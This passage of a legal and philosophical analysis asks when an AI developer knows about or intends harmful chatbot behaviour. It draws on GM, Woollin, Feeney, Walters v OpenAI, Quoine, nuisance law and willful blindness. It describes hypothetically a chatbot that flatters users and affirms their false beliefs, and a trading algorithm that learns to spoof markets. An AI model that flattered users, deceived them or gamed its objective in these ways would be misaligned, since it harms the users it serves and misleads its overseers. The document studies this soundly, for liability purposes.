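Diamantis proposes a sliding test based on effort and obviousness. Effort is how hard it would be for the company to manage the information, and obviousness is how well comparable companies would do with the same information. The easier and more obvious the connection between pieces of information, the stronger the case that the company knew.

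Suppose the chatbot company's test results, release plan and support statistics all go to the same manager every Monday. Connecting them would take a few minutes, and most competitors would probably do it. The company would have a hard time denying that it knew about the danger even before the memo. The case that it knew would be much weaker if the figure about distressed users appeared only in a spreadsheet used to plan staffing.

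The comparison with other companies makes the test look a lot like negligence. It is narrower because it covers only information a company already has, whereas a company can be negligent for never testing its product. But a company that fails to make an obvious connection may still be only careless, so the test seems more useful for deciding when to treat a company as if it knew than for deciding whether it did. It could also be too lenient in an industry with only a few leading companies, because if every developer ignored its support data, none would look unusual.

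Elliott would instead use the employees' combined information to show that the company had what it needed to obey the law. The court would then ask whether the company's internal controls were good enough to use that information. Elliott borrows the example of a thermostat, which reduces every temperature to "too hot" or "too cold". This works as long as nothing important is lost. A developer whose release reports give only an average rate of bad behavior may be leaving out the fact that most of it happens to distressed users. That would be a fault in how the company designed its reports, which is different from intending the harm.

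### The General Motors ignition switch

For years, General Motors failed to connect facts that different parts of the company already had. It sold millions of small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump could move the switch out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. The company did not start recalling the cars until February 2014. Diamantis cites a news report that the defect was blamed for more than 120 deaths.

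General Motors hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. His 2014 report found that an engineer had approved the switch in 2002 even though it did not meet the company's specifications. Other engineers learned that the cars could stall but treated this as a matter of customer convenience, because they did not realize that the airbags would stop working too. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper connected the switch to an airbag failure in a crash report. General Motors had a copy in its files, but the people investigating the airbags did not use it. The engineer who approved the switch had also changed its design in 2006 without changing the part number, so investigators could not see why newer cars did not have the same problem.

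Much of this fits the idea of distributed knowledge. On Diamantis's test, the trooper's report would be strong evidence that the connection was obvious, since someone outside the company had made it while investigating a single crash. The D.C. Circuit's approach would depend more on why General Motors missed the connection. Reckless disregard of the warnings would be enough, but an honest failure to share information would not.

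In September 2015, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal investigation. Prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud and with hiding the defect from regulators, but agreed to drop the charges if it met certain conditions. The case focused on the period from the spring of 2012 to the recall. The company admitted that some of its staff knew during that time that the switch could disable the airbags, so prosecutors did not have to combine what different employees had known in earlier years. The charges concerned concealment, so prosecutors also did not have to show that the company meant to hurt drivers.

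### Automated logs and AI monitors

AI developers also store a great deal of information that no employee has looked at. The US Supreme Court considered a simpler version of this problem in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a defamation case about an advertisement with false statements. The newspaper had earlier stories in its files that could have revealed the errors. As Solow recounts, the Court held that having the stories on file did not prove that the newspaper knew the advertisement was false. The people responsible for publishing it had to have the required state of mind. The case was about protecting the press, so it may not apply to a company that sells a chatbot, but the distinction between storing a document and knowing what is in it is sensible.

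The same is true of a log of conversations. The instruction in the Boston case counted what employees knew from their work, so under that instruction a log that nobody has read would add nothing to what the company knew.

An automated monitor makes a company's ignorance harder to defend because it identifies which conversations to check. Suppose a monitor flags 20,000 conversations in which the chatbot may have affirmed a false belief. Some of the flags may be wrong, but an analyst could estimate how many are correct by reading 200 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random. At three minutes each, this would take about ten hours. If 150 of them were real cases, the analyst could be about 95% sure that between 69% and 81% of all the flags were correct, or roughly 13,800 to 16,200 conversations. A developer that never does this ten-hour check does poorly on Diamantis's effort factor. If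 it avoids the check because it suspects what it will find, a court may treat it as willfully blind.

Some monitors also act on what they detect, for example by ending a conversation, without telling any employee. Bant's account of companies that think through their systems would make it difficult for the developer to claim it knew nothing, since its own system detects the behavior and responds to it. The people who set up the monitor also know what kind of behavior it is meant to detect. They may not know how often the behavior occurs or whether the monitor misses most cases, so the monitor is evidence that the company knew of a possible problem, but not that it knew how serious the problem was.

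An AI system with access to the test results, the release plan and the support statistics could also do the work of the memo's author, putting the three facts together and producing a warning. Under the Boston instruction, the warning would add nothing to what the company knows until an employee read it. Under Diamantis's test, the system could matter as soon as the developer had it, because connecting the facts would then take almost no effort. A company that sells AI systems for analyzing documents would find it especially hard to argue that comparing three of its own reports was too much work.

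## Whether knowing that a side effect will occur amounts to intending it

Once someone at the hypothetical chatbot company has written the memo, the company can hardly deny knowing that its chatbot affirms users' false beliefs. Whether it intends this depends on the argument's second premise, that going ahead while knowing a result will follow can amount to intending it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham named this oblique intent in 1789, and lawyers still disagree about whether it is really intent. Courts use several tests, and the same company can meet one test for intent but not another.

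### Virtual certainty

The English test comes from murder cases, of which the leading one is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Prosecutors accepted that the father had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jurors they could still find intent if he must have realized there was a "substantial risk" of such injury, and they convicted him of murder.

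The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Lord Steyn wrote that the judge had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness". If a defendant did not aim at a result, jurors may find that he intended it only if he foresaw it as virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention. Earlier judges had tried lower thresholds. In 1974, the court upheld the murder conviction of a woman who burned down a romantic rival's house and killed the rival's children, but the three judges in the majority each gave a different test. One thought it was enough that she realized there was a serious risk.

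Steyn accepted that, under the higher threshold, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape a murder conviction, because the terrorist did not foresee that death as virtually certain. Steyn thought this tolerable, since manslaughter can also carry a life sentence.

The threshold of near certainty matters only when the defendant was not aiming at the result. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 guidance on answering questions in the book*, written for law students, gives the example of a man who acts in order to kill someone and so intends the death even if he thinks his plan is unlikely to succeed. Similarly, a developer that wanted its chatbot to flatter people would intend the flattery however rare it was, while a developer that only foresaw the flattery would have to be almost sure of it to count as intending it.

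English lawyers still dispute whether foreseeing a virtual certainty is a kind of intent or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. But the standard instruction permits jurors to find intent in such a case but does not require it, and in 2003 the Court of Appeal treated it as a rule of evidence. Justice Edelman took a similar position in the Captain Cook College case.

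The chatbot company's memo easily meets the threshold of virtual certainty for the behavior over 500 long conversations. But murder requires intent to kill or to cause serious injury, and the memo gives no figure for deaths or serious injuries. Suppose one affirmed belief in 10,000 leads to a serious injury. The 500 conversations would include about ten affirmed beliefs, so the chance of a serious injury would be about 1 in 1,000, and the company would have good reason to expect none.

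A court has to decide which result the law requires a developer to have intended. In *United States v. Morris*, for example, prosecutors had to prove that the man who released a computer worm intended the unauthorized access, but they did not have to prove that he intended the damage.

### Three American tests

Under the Model Penal Code, the chatbot company knowingly affirms false beliefs once it has the memo, but it does so purposely only if affirming them is its aim. Knowledge would be enough for most crimes, but a few, including many forms of attempt, require purpose.

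The Restatement (Third) of Torts treats both states of mind as intent. In one of its examples, the owner of an aluminum smelter knows that particles from the plant will land on neighboring property and damage it. The owner regrets the damage but causes it intentionally, because the owner knows it is substantially certain to happen. Under the wording of this rule, the chatbot company intends the behavior described in the memo, whatever its reasons for keeping it.

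US constitutional law is stricter and requires more than knowledge of an effect to prove a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators knew that the law would keep women out of good jobs, but the Court upheld it. Helen Feeney, who challenged the law, had to show that the state chose or reaffirmed it at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its effect on women.

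The Court added that when a harmful effect is inevitable, a judge may infer that the lawmakers wanted it. In Feeney's case the inference failed because the state had a believable reason to help veterans, and the law also disadvantaged many men. The Court therefore treated knowledge of the effect as evidence of purpose that other evidence could outweigh.

The tests differ most clearly over the two versions of the chatbot company in the earlier discussion of shipping a flaw. One version keeps the chatbot's flattery because it brings users back, while the other keeps it only because the available fix would make the chatbot's medical answers worse.

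| Test, applied to the behavior | Kept to bring users back | Kept for the medical answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual certainty (*Woollin*) | Intended | A jury could find it intended |
| Model Penal Code | Purpose | Knowledge, but not purpose |
| Restatement (Third), as worded | Intended | Intended |
| "Because of" (*Feeney*) | Intended | Not intended |

These courts' disagreement is unsurprising because they were deciding different kinds of cases. Feeney wanted the Court to strike down a law, while a tort plaintiff wants compensation. Steyn said that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout criminal law. A company that wants the flattery because it is profitable intends it under every test, so the second premise matters mainly for a company that would rather not have the behavior.

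### Fixing the side effect

It is often hard to tell whether someone acted because of an effect or in spite of it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a method they developed for judging the intentions of AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

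In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

For the full definition, let *a* be the action that the agent takes and *a*′ an alternative. A setting is one way that all the chance events could turn out. The agent intended to cause a set of outcomes *o* in setting *e* if there is a set of outcomes *y* that includes *o*, and a set of settings *w* that includes *e* and in which *a* causes *y*, such that:

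1. guaranteeing that *a*′ also caused *y* in the settings *w* would make *a*′ just as good as *a*
2. no smaller part of *y* and *w* would be enough to do this

If *U* measures how well things turn out for the agent, condition 1 means that the expected value of *U* under *a*′, with *y* guaranteed in *w*, is at least as high as its expected value under *a*. Condition 2 excludes outcomes that play no part in the agent's reasons. Ward and colleagues illustrate it with a woman who gives to charity to help people, look good and save tax, and who also ends up on the charity's mailing list. She intends the three benefits but doesn't intend to join the mailing list.

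Suppose the chatbot company would earn $100 million from the old version and $95 million from a version that no longer flatters people. In one case, the whole difference comes from users who return for the flattery. If the new version's users were somehow certain to get the same flattery, it would also earn $100 million and the company would have no reason to prefer the old one, so the company intends the flattery. In the other case, the new version earns less because it gives worse medical answers. Even if its users were certain to get the flattery, it would still earn $95 million and the company would still choose the old one, so the flattery is a side effect.

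Motives are often mixed. If $3 million of the difference came from flattery and $2 million from medical answers, guaranteeing only one would not make up the difference. Guaranteeing both would, so the company would intend both. A respectable second reason for keeping a behavior therefore does not exempt a developer from this definition if the developer also needed the first reason.

The definition also depends on what the agent believes. A developer that has never checked whether flattery brings users back, and does not believe it does, cannot be keeping the flattery for that reason.

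Read strictly, Condition 2 implies that the company intends only the flattery that keeps users who would otherwise have left, since flattering someone who would have come back anyway earns it nothing. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because the company made one decision for all its users and did not know which of them the flattery would keep.

A company also has no single written measure of how well things are going. Ward and colleagues offer a version of the definition based on behavior alone, which gives the same answers if the agent always adapts as well as possible when circumstances change. Few companies adapt that well, but their reactions can still be evidence of what they intend. If a developer removes flattery from its business product, where it earns nothing extra, but keeps it in the consumer product, where removing it would be just as easy, the developer is probably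 keeping it for the money.

### Oblique intent for algorithms

Ward and colleagues aim to define direct intent. They take several of their requirements from Hal Ashton, who has drafted definitions of intent for algorithms based on criminal law, but Ashton would also include oblique intent.

Ashton is particularly concerned with crimes in which the purpose makes the conduct wrong. One is spoofing, in which a trader places large orders while planning to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Placing and canceling orders is otherwise legal, and US regulators say that recklessness is not enough for the offense. Suppose a bank trains an algorithm to maximize profit within risk limits, and the algorithm learns to spoof. No court can convict the algorithm, and the bank may never have wanted it to spoof. Ashton worries that companies might use algorithms for such work to reduce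 their own liability.

Oblique intent makes it harder to excuse harm that an algorithm predicts. Without it, almost any such harm could count as a mere side effect of the goal the algorithm was trained to pursue. A testable definition of intent would also make it harder for the algorithm's owner to deny knowing what the algorithm was doing, and would help the owner correct it before using it. Ashton does not claim, however, that intent in the algorithm would prove intent in its owner.

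This is a good reason for developers to test for foreseen harms as well as desired effects. It supports the second premise less directly, because it mainly concerns what an owner should know. Whether the owner's knowledge counts as intent depends on the legal test.

### A thousand victims nobody can name

Large numbers make almost any flaw a certainty. Suppose a harmful behavior occurs in one conversation in a million, and a chatbot has a billion conversations. If *p* is the chance of the behavior in each conversation and *n* is the number of conversations, the expected number of cases is *np*, or 1,000. If the conversations do not affect one another, the chance of at least one case is

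1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000,000

The chance that there will be no cases is less than 1 in 10^434, and the developer can be about 95% sure that the total will be between 938 and 1,062. Yet a user who has 100 conversations has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering the behavior, and nobody can predict which users will.

A small company running the same model for 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a single case. If substantial certainty is enough for intent, the large company intends the harm and the small one does not, even though both made the same choice about the same model and exposed each user to the same risk.

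Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, examined this problem in a 2012 article on statistical knowledge. The owner of a large construction project may know from experience that about five workers will be seriously hurt. We would not ordinarily say that the owner knowingly injures them, and if the site is as safe as reasonably possible, the owner may not even be negligent. An owner who knows that one worker is trapped nearby and goes ahead with blasting anyway is far more culpable, though only one person will be hurt.

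Simons thinks the law is largely right to distinguish these cases. The benefits of the work may justify each small risk, and taking many justified risks does not make any of them unjustified. Otherwise, someone who built ten safe towers would be more to blame than someone who built one, and could escape that blame by splitting the business into ten companies.

The Restatement reaches a similar result by limiting the substantial-certainty test. In a comment, it advises courts to apply the test only when the defendant knows that the harm will befall a particular victim, or someone within a small group of potential victims in a localized area. A railroad knows that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife maker knows that some customers will cut themselves, but neither intends those injuries.

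This limit removes much of the Restatement's apparent support for the second premise. The memo at the chatbot company does not identify any particular user. A court that followed the comment would probably find no intent if the company kept the behavior only for the sake of its medical answers.

Simons's reasoning protects a developer only if each small risk is justified. A one-in-a-million risk of harm may be worth taking for useful medical answers. It is harder to justify if the only benefit is that users stay a little longer, and repeating it a billion times does not make it easier to justify. A developer that takes the risk for that benefit might be reckless even if it does not intend the harm.

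A chatbot developer can also know much more about its potential victims than a knife maker can, because it has accounts and conversation logs. If a monitor reports that the chatbot has affirmed one user's delusion every night for three weeks, and an employee reads the report, the company knows about a particular person. A trial of a new model with 200 selected users might also come close to the Restatement's small group, although the users would not be in one place. The comment was written with factories and railroads in mind, so courts would have to decide whether an online group counts.

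Before release, a developer may have no reliable estimate of how often a rare behavior occurs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million conversations, the developer would have to test about three million and find no cases. After release, the developer may have a billion real conversations to search, so any excuse it had for not knowing the rate may be gone within months.

### Walters v. OpenAI

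A Georgia court considered whether a developer's general knowledge that its chatbot makes mistakes makes it liable for a false statement the chatbot produces. In 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the group, according to the ABA Journal. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

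Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, separates the three grounds for the decision. A reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT while knowing that it would sometimes invent things. Cason replied, in passages quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that no case makes a publisher negligent merely because it "knows it can make a mistake". She wrote that Walters's theory would make any developer that operates a large language model liable for its errors, however careful the developer was, which would amount to strict liability.

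As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. AEI, a think tank, notes that actual malice concerns what the defendant thinks at the time of publication. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made things up, but there was no evidence that anyone there knew what it was telling Riehl about Walters.

Cason also relied on OpenAI's efforts to prevent such errors. An expert for the company testified that it had gone to "great lengths" to reduce them, and Walters offered nothing in reply. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that these efforts and the company's warnings to users ruled out a finding that it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Walters had objected in a brief to giving warnings so much weight, comparing OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins by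 saying, "I don't know if this is true or not" (described in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025).

The ruling only weakly supports the distinction between statistical and individual knowledge. It comes from a state trial court, and Walters had a poor case because Riehl found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman therefore thinks the opinion offers only limited guidance. He also warns that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care.

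The case might have gone differently if Walters had told OpenAI about the false accusation and ChatGPT had then repeated it, because the company would have known about a specific falsehood about a specific person. Cason's reasoning would also help a developer less if it had found a pattern of harm and made no effort to reduce it. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its launch, after it began producing Nazi propaganda. Krook argues that failures like this made similar problems foreseeable in any new launch. Walters lost partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done about such problems.

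### What people call intentional

If lawyers cannot agree on what intent means, we can look at how other people use the word. The philosopher Joshua Knobe studied this in 2003 with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read about a vice president who tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The other half read the same story, except that the program helps the environment.

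Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. His knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories, so the difference must have come from whether the side effect was good or bad. Knobe found a similar pattern when 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to a hill. When the move put the soldiers in danger, 77% called that side effect intentional, compared with 30% when it took them out of danger.

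The result has held up well. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments around the world, tested the chairman story on about 8,000 people and found a larger difference than Knobe had.

The chairman's attitude seems to matter, so his resemblance to a developer that ignores a memo may support the second premise less than it first appears to. Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian (2008) described a city planner who cleans up toxic waste while knowing, and regretting, that this will put people out of work. Most participants said the planner did not increase unemployment intentionally. The company that keeps flattery for the sake of its medical answers is more like the planner. None of these experiments involved an AI developer, and people may judge a company differently when its product surprised it.

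People are also less willing to say that the chairman had the intention of harming the environment than to say that he harmed it intentionally. Their answers therefore depend on which form of the word a researcher uses.

Jurors bring these habits of speech to court, which is a reason for the law not to depart too far from ordinary usage. English judges were sometimes advised to tell a puzzled jury only that "intention" is an ordinary English word. Steyn called this unhelpful, and Knobe's results suggest why. If people call a side effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, a court cannot treat that label as an independent reason to disapprove of it more.

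Legal training does not seem to change this pattern. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) found that professional judges were also more likely to call a side effect intentional the worse it was. Knobe thinks such judgments reflect how the concept of intentional action works, while other researchers consider them a bias. On either view, lawmakers who want knowledge to count as intent should write that into the law rather than rely on jurors' understanding of the word.

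### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense, directly opposes the second premise. On this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause on purpose. In its usual form, it sets four conditions:

- the act is not wrong in itself
- the person intends only the good effect
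- the bad effect is not the means to the good one
- the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one

Anscombe's doctor, who gives a dying patient a painkiller that may well kill the patient, can meet all four conditions. A company that keeps a flattering model for its medical answers can also meet them, if those answers do enough good. A company that keeps the model flattering to bring users back fails the third condition, because it uses the flattery to get them to return.

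That second company could describe its plan more narrowly, saying that it wants users to feel appreciated and that their false beliefs are only a side effect. In 1967, Philippa Foot imagined cave explorers making a similar argument. They are trapped by rising water because a fat man is stuck in the only exit, so they blow him up with dynamite, then say that they intended only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death. Almost nobody would accept this, since the death is too close to what they planned. If a chatbot pleases people by telling them that their false beliefs are true, affirming those beliefs is just as close to the company's plan. If it instead pleased them with a friendly tone that happened to make some of them too trusting, the company could more plausibly call that trust a side effect.

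Other philosophers doubt that intention should decide what a person may do. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argued that intention reflects a person's character, while whether the act is permissible depends mostly on the reasons for and against it. If a user suffers a breakdown after weeks of flattery, the company's regret about the flattery does not lessen the harm. On this view, a regulator should ask whether the medical benefits justify the harm, regardless of the company's attitude.

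Even defenders of double effect do not think a good motive is enough. Michael Walzer, writing about civilian deaths in war, argued in 1977 that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if that requires some sacrifice from them. By this standard, a company that leaves flattery in a model because removing it would worsen the model's medical answers would have to keep looking, at its own expense, for a fix that preserves those answers.

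## When leaving a behavior in place counts as adopting it

The argument's third premise is that leaving a behavior in place is something a company does. Suppose the chatbot company trains its model in January, gets the memo about affirmed false beliefs in March, and releases the next version with the same behavior in June. Nobody at the company intended the behavior in January, because nobody knew about it. That doesn't settle whether the company intended it in April and May, when the old model was still running unchanged, or in June.

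### A program that trades at midnight

Judges on the Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed about a similar problem of timing in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed little supervision. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders, and the orders gradually ran out. Six days later, Quoine's system calculated that two customers might not be able to repay their loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. B2C2's software was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

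B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written that price into the software as a fallback, mainly to keep it running safely if the exchange ran short of orders. When he saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Under Singapore law, a court may refuse to enforce a contract if one party knew the other was making a fundamental mistake. But the two programs had traded with nobody watching, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and when.

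The trial judge considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the software. Four of the five appeal judges considered what he knew up to the moment of each trade. They thought it would be wrong to ignore what someone running a program has learned if that person discovers a mistake and lets the program continue in order to profit from it. Boonen did not learn of the mistake until the trades were over, so B2C2 won on this point. The majority had also found that the customers' mistake did not concern the terms of the contract, so its reasoning about knowledge was partly an alternative ground for its decision.

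Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and such a trader would plainly have thought that something had broken. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He also thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the profit after recognizing the error. He compared B2C2 to a car buyer in one of his earlier cases, who found that the seller had left a valuable number plate on the car by mistake. The buyer had done nothing wrong in receiving the plate, but owed its value once he knew he had not paid for it and refused to give it back.

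A court that took the majority's approach to the chatbot company could treat a conversation in February differently from one in April, even though the same model produced both. Lord Mance's approach would also raise the question of whether the company may keep its February earnings. The judges were deciding whether a contract should stand, so even Lord Mance did not suggest that B2C2 had intended the error.

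B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself, so it made sense to ask him why. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, and nobody at the invented company chose flattery. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". For a trained model, what the developer learned while running it matters much more than what the developer knew during training, which will often reveal little.

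The majority also answered critics who said that no programmer could know about a particular future mistake. The judges thought it was enough for a programmer to know the type of mistake and design the program to exploit it. Boonen would have lost if he had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price and had set it for that reason. Similarly, a developer can take advantage of its chatbot's flattery without knowing which user the chatbot will flatter next.

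### Ratification

Under the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, accepting an unauthorized act after it happens can have the same effect as authorizing it from the start. Suppose an employee orders a truck for a company without permission. If the manager finds out and starts using the truck for deliveries, the company has ratified the purchase and must pay for it.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the manager does not have to announce this decision. Conduct is enough if it justifies a reasonable assumption that the company consents. The company must also know the material facts, such as the price. A manager who had good reason to ask about the price but went ahead without asking may have accepted the risk of being wrong. The company must ratify the whole transaction, so it cannot keep the truck and refuse to pay for it.

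Under this rule, the chatbot company's June release would count as consent to the behavior in the memo. But a company can ratify an act only if the one who did it was acting, or claimed to be acting, as its agent. The Restatement says that a computer program is a tool of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent. On a strict reading, the company could ratify an engineer's unauthorized change to the reward signal, but not the chatbot's flattery.

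Gervais and Nay would be more flexible, applying existing rules, including agency law, to AI systems, which they describe as "non-personal agents". US statutes on electronic contracts already recognize "electronic agents", programs that can make a binding contract without a person reviewing it. Gervais and Nay say that deciding to deploy such a program supplies the necessary intent. But if deployment is enough to bind the company, the company is bound before it discovers the behavior, and ratification adds little.

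Ratification also concerns who is responsible for an act, not what anyone intended when it happened. The manager who keeps the truck in March did not intend to buy it in January. Hilbert uses the word more loosely when describing his last layer. Courts also consider ratification by managers when awarding punitive damages. For a trained behavior, the rule is most useful for showing that a company can consent through its actions, but only if it knows what it is consenting to.

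### The pipe in the ditch

English law has long dealt with people who find a hazard on their land that they did not put there. The leading case is *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (House of Lords, 1940), which the UK Supreme Court summarized in *Jalla and another v Shell International Trading and Shipping Co Ltd* (2023). A county council trespassed on the defendants' land and laid a pipe in a ditch to carry away rainwater. The council put a grating on top of the pipe instead of at its entrance, where it would have kept out leaves. The defendants knew about the unguarded pipe, or should have. Three years later, the pipe became blocked in a heavy storm, and the ditch flooded a neighbor's land.

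The House of Lords held the defendants liable for nuisance, which means unduly interfering with a neighbor's use of land. *Occupier Responsible for Nuisance in adopting it*, a summary of the speeches, gives Viscount Maugham's definitions. An occupier who knows or is presumed to know about a nuisance "continues" it by failing to take reasonable steps to end it, despite having ample time. An occupier "adopts" it by making any use of the structure that constitutes it. Maugham thought the defendants had done both, the second by using the pipe.

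Lord Porter answered the objection that the defendants knew only that the pipe might become blocked. He thought it was enough that they knew of a situation that could cause a flood at any time and did nothing. The chatbot company's version of this excuse is weaker, because its memo describes behavior that already occurs in 2% of long conversations.

The company is also in a weaker position than these defendants because it made the model, and English law holds the creator of a nuisance responsible without proof that they continued or adopted it. But the comparison favors the company in another respect, because the defendants could have fixed the problem by moving a grating, while removing a trained behavior may make the model worse at something else.

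But nuisance is a poor model for intent. An occupier can continue a nuisance without actually knowing about it, and Maugham thought that an occupier "oblivious of what is happening under his eyes" was no better off than an attentive one. His idea of adoption is also very broad, since it covers the defendants, who used the pipe for drainage but had no use for the flood. A developer that runs a model uses all of it, so on Maugham's definition almost every developer would adopt every flaw in its product. A finding of intent would require the developer to be using the flattery itself.

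A more recent case, described in Forsters' *Supreme Court Judgment allows nuisance claims to be brought*, comes closer to that. The UK Supreme Court ruled against United Utilities, a water company whose sewers and treatment works discharged waste into the Manchester Ship Canal when they exceeded their capacity. It held that the company had caused or adopted the pollution because it had deliberately designed its system to discharge into the canal. The discharge was part of how the system worked, much as flattery would be part of how a business worked if it depended on flattery to keep users.

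The judgment in that case, as given in vLex's *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd*, repeats the 1940 case's statement that responsibility rests on "possession and control" of the land. Control also mattered in the Shell case. The claimants said that oil from a 2011 spill off Nigeria was still on their land, so the nuisance was continuing even though the leak had stopped after about six hours. The courts disagreed, because the spill was a single event and the oil was its consequence. The Court of Appeal noted that the defendants had no control over the oil once it reached the claimants' land. It contrasted the spill with a tree whose roots keep damaging a neighbor's building, where the source of the damage is still there.

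A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers is like the owner of the tree, since it can change or withdraw the model at any time. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is more like the oil company. It can improve the next version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Its main decision about whether to keep a behavior therefore comes before publication.

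### When doing nothing breaches a duty

Criminal law generally punishes people for failing to act only if they had a legal duty to act. Someone who watches a stranger drown usually commits no crime in England or most of the United States, but a parent who watches their child drown may be committing one. The chatbot company could try to invoke this rule by saying it did nothing to the model after March.

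Two English cases show why this defense would probably fail. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a police officer's foot and left it there while the officer repeatedly told him to move. The court assumed he had driven onto the foot by accident. He argued that he had done nothing afterward, but two of the three judges upheld his conviction for assault. They treated driving onto the foot and staying there as one continuing act, which became an assault when he decided to stay. The third judge thought leaving the car where it was could not count as an act.

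In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smoldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, though by accident, and failed to take reasonable steps to deal with it once he knew about it.

Running a chatbot is more like keeping the car on the officer's foot, and is a clearer case of acting. The company's servers write a new reply to every message, so the company is still acting even if no employee touches the model. The third premise is therefore fairly easy to defend for a company that runs its own model. The squatter's case is more relevant to people whom the chatbot misled before March. The company cannot undo those conversations, but a court might expect it to warn the users if their false beliefs still put them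 in danger.

A duty to act can also arise when someone learns of a danger that they did not cause. Hilbert cites a case in which parents had a duty to keep supervising their child after learning of harmful conduct online. In 1979, the English Court of Appeal held that landowners owed their neighbors a duty of care over soil that was sliding onto nearby houses through natural causes. How much a landowner must do in such cases depends partly on what they can afford, and under a similar rule a large AI company would have to do more than a small one.

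Breaching one of these duties does not by itself prove intent. The driver chose to leave his car on the officer's foot, while the squatter probably did not want to burn the house down. A developer that is merely slow to deal with a known behavior is more like the squatter.

### Choosing not to look

A rule that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason to avoid learning things. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally and copied everything except its cosmetic features. That fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed the patent,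 and Pentalpha began supplying fryers to American retailers.

SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing the retailers to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held that this required knowledge of the infringement, and that "deliberate indifference to a known risk" was not enough. But Pentalpha still lost because the evidence supported a finding of willful blindness, which has two requirements:

- the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists
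- the defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact

The second requirement, deliberate avoidance, separates willful blindness from recklessness. The Model Penal Code does not include this requirement. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist.

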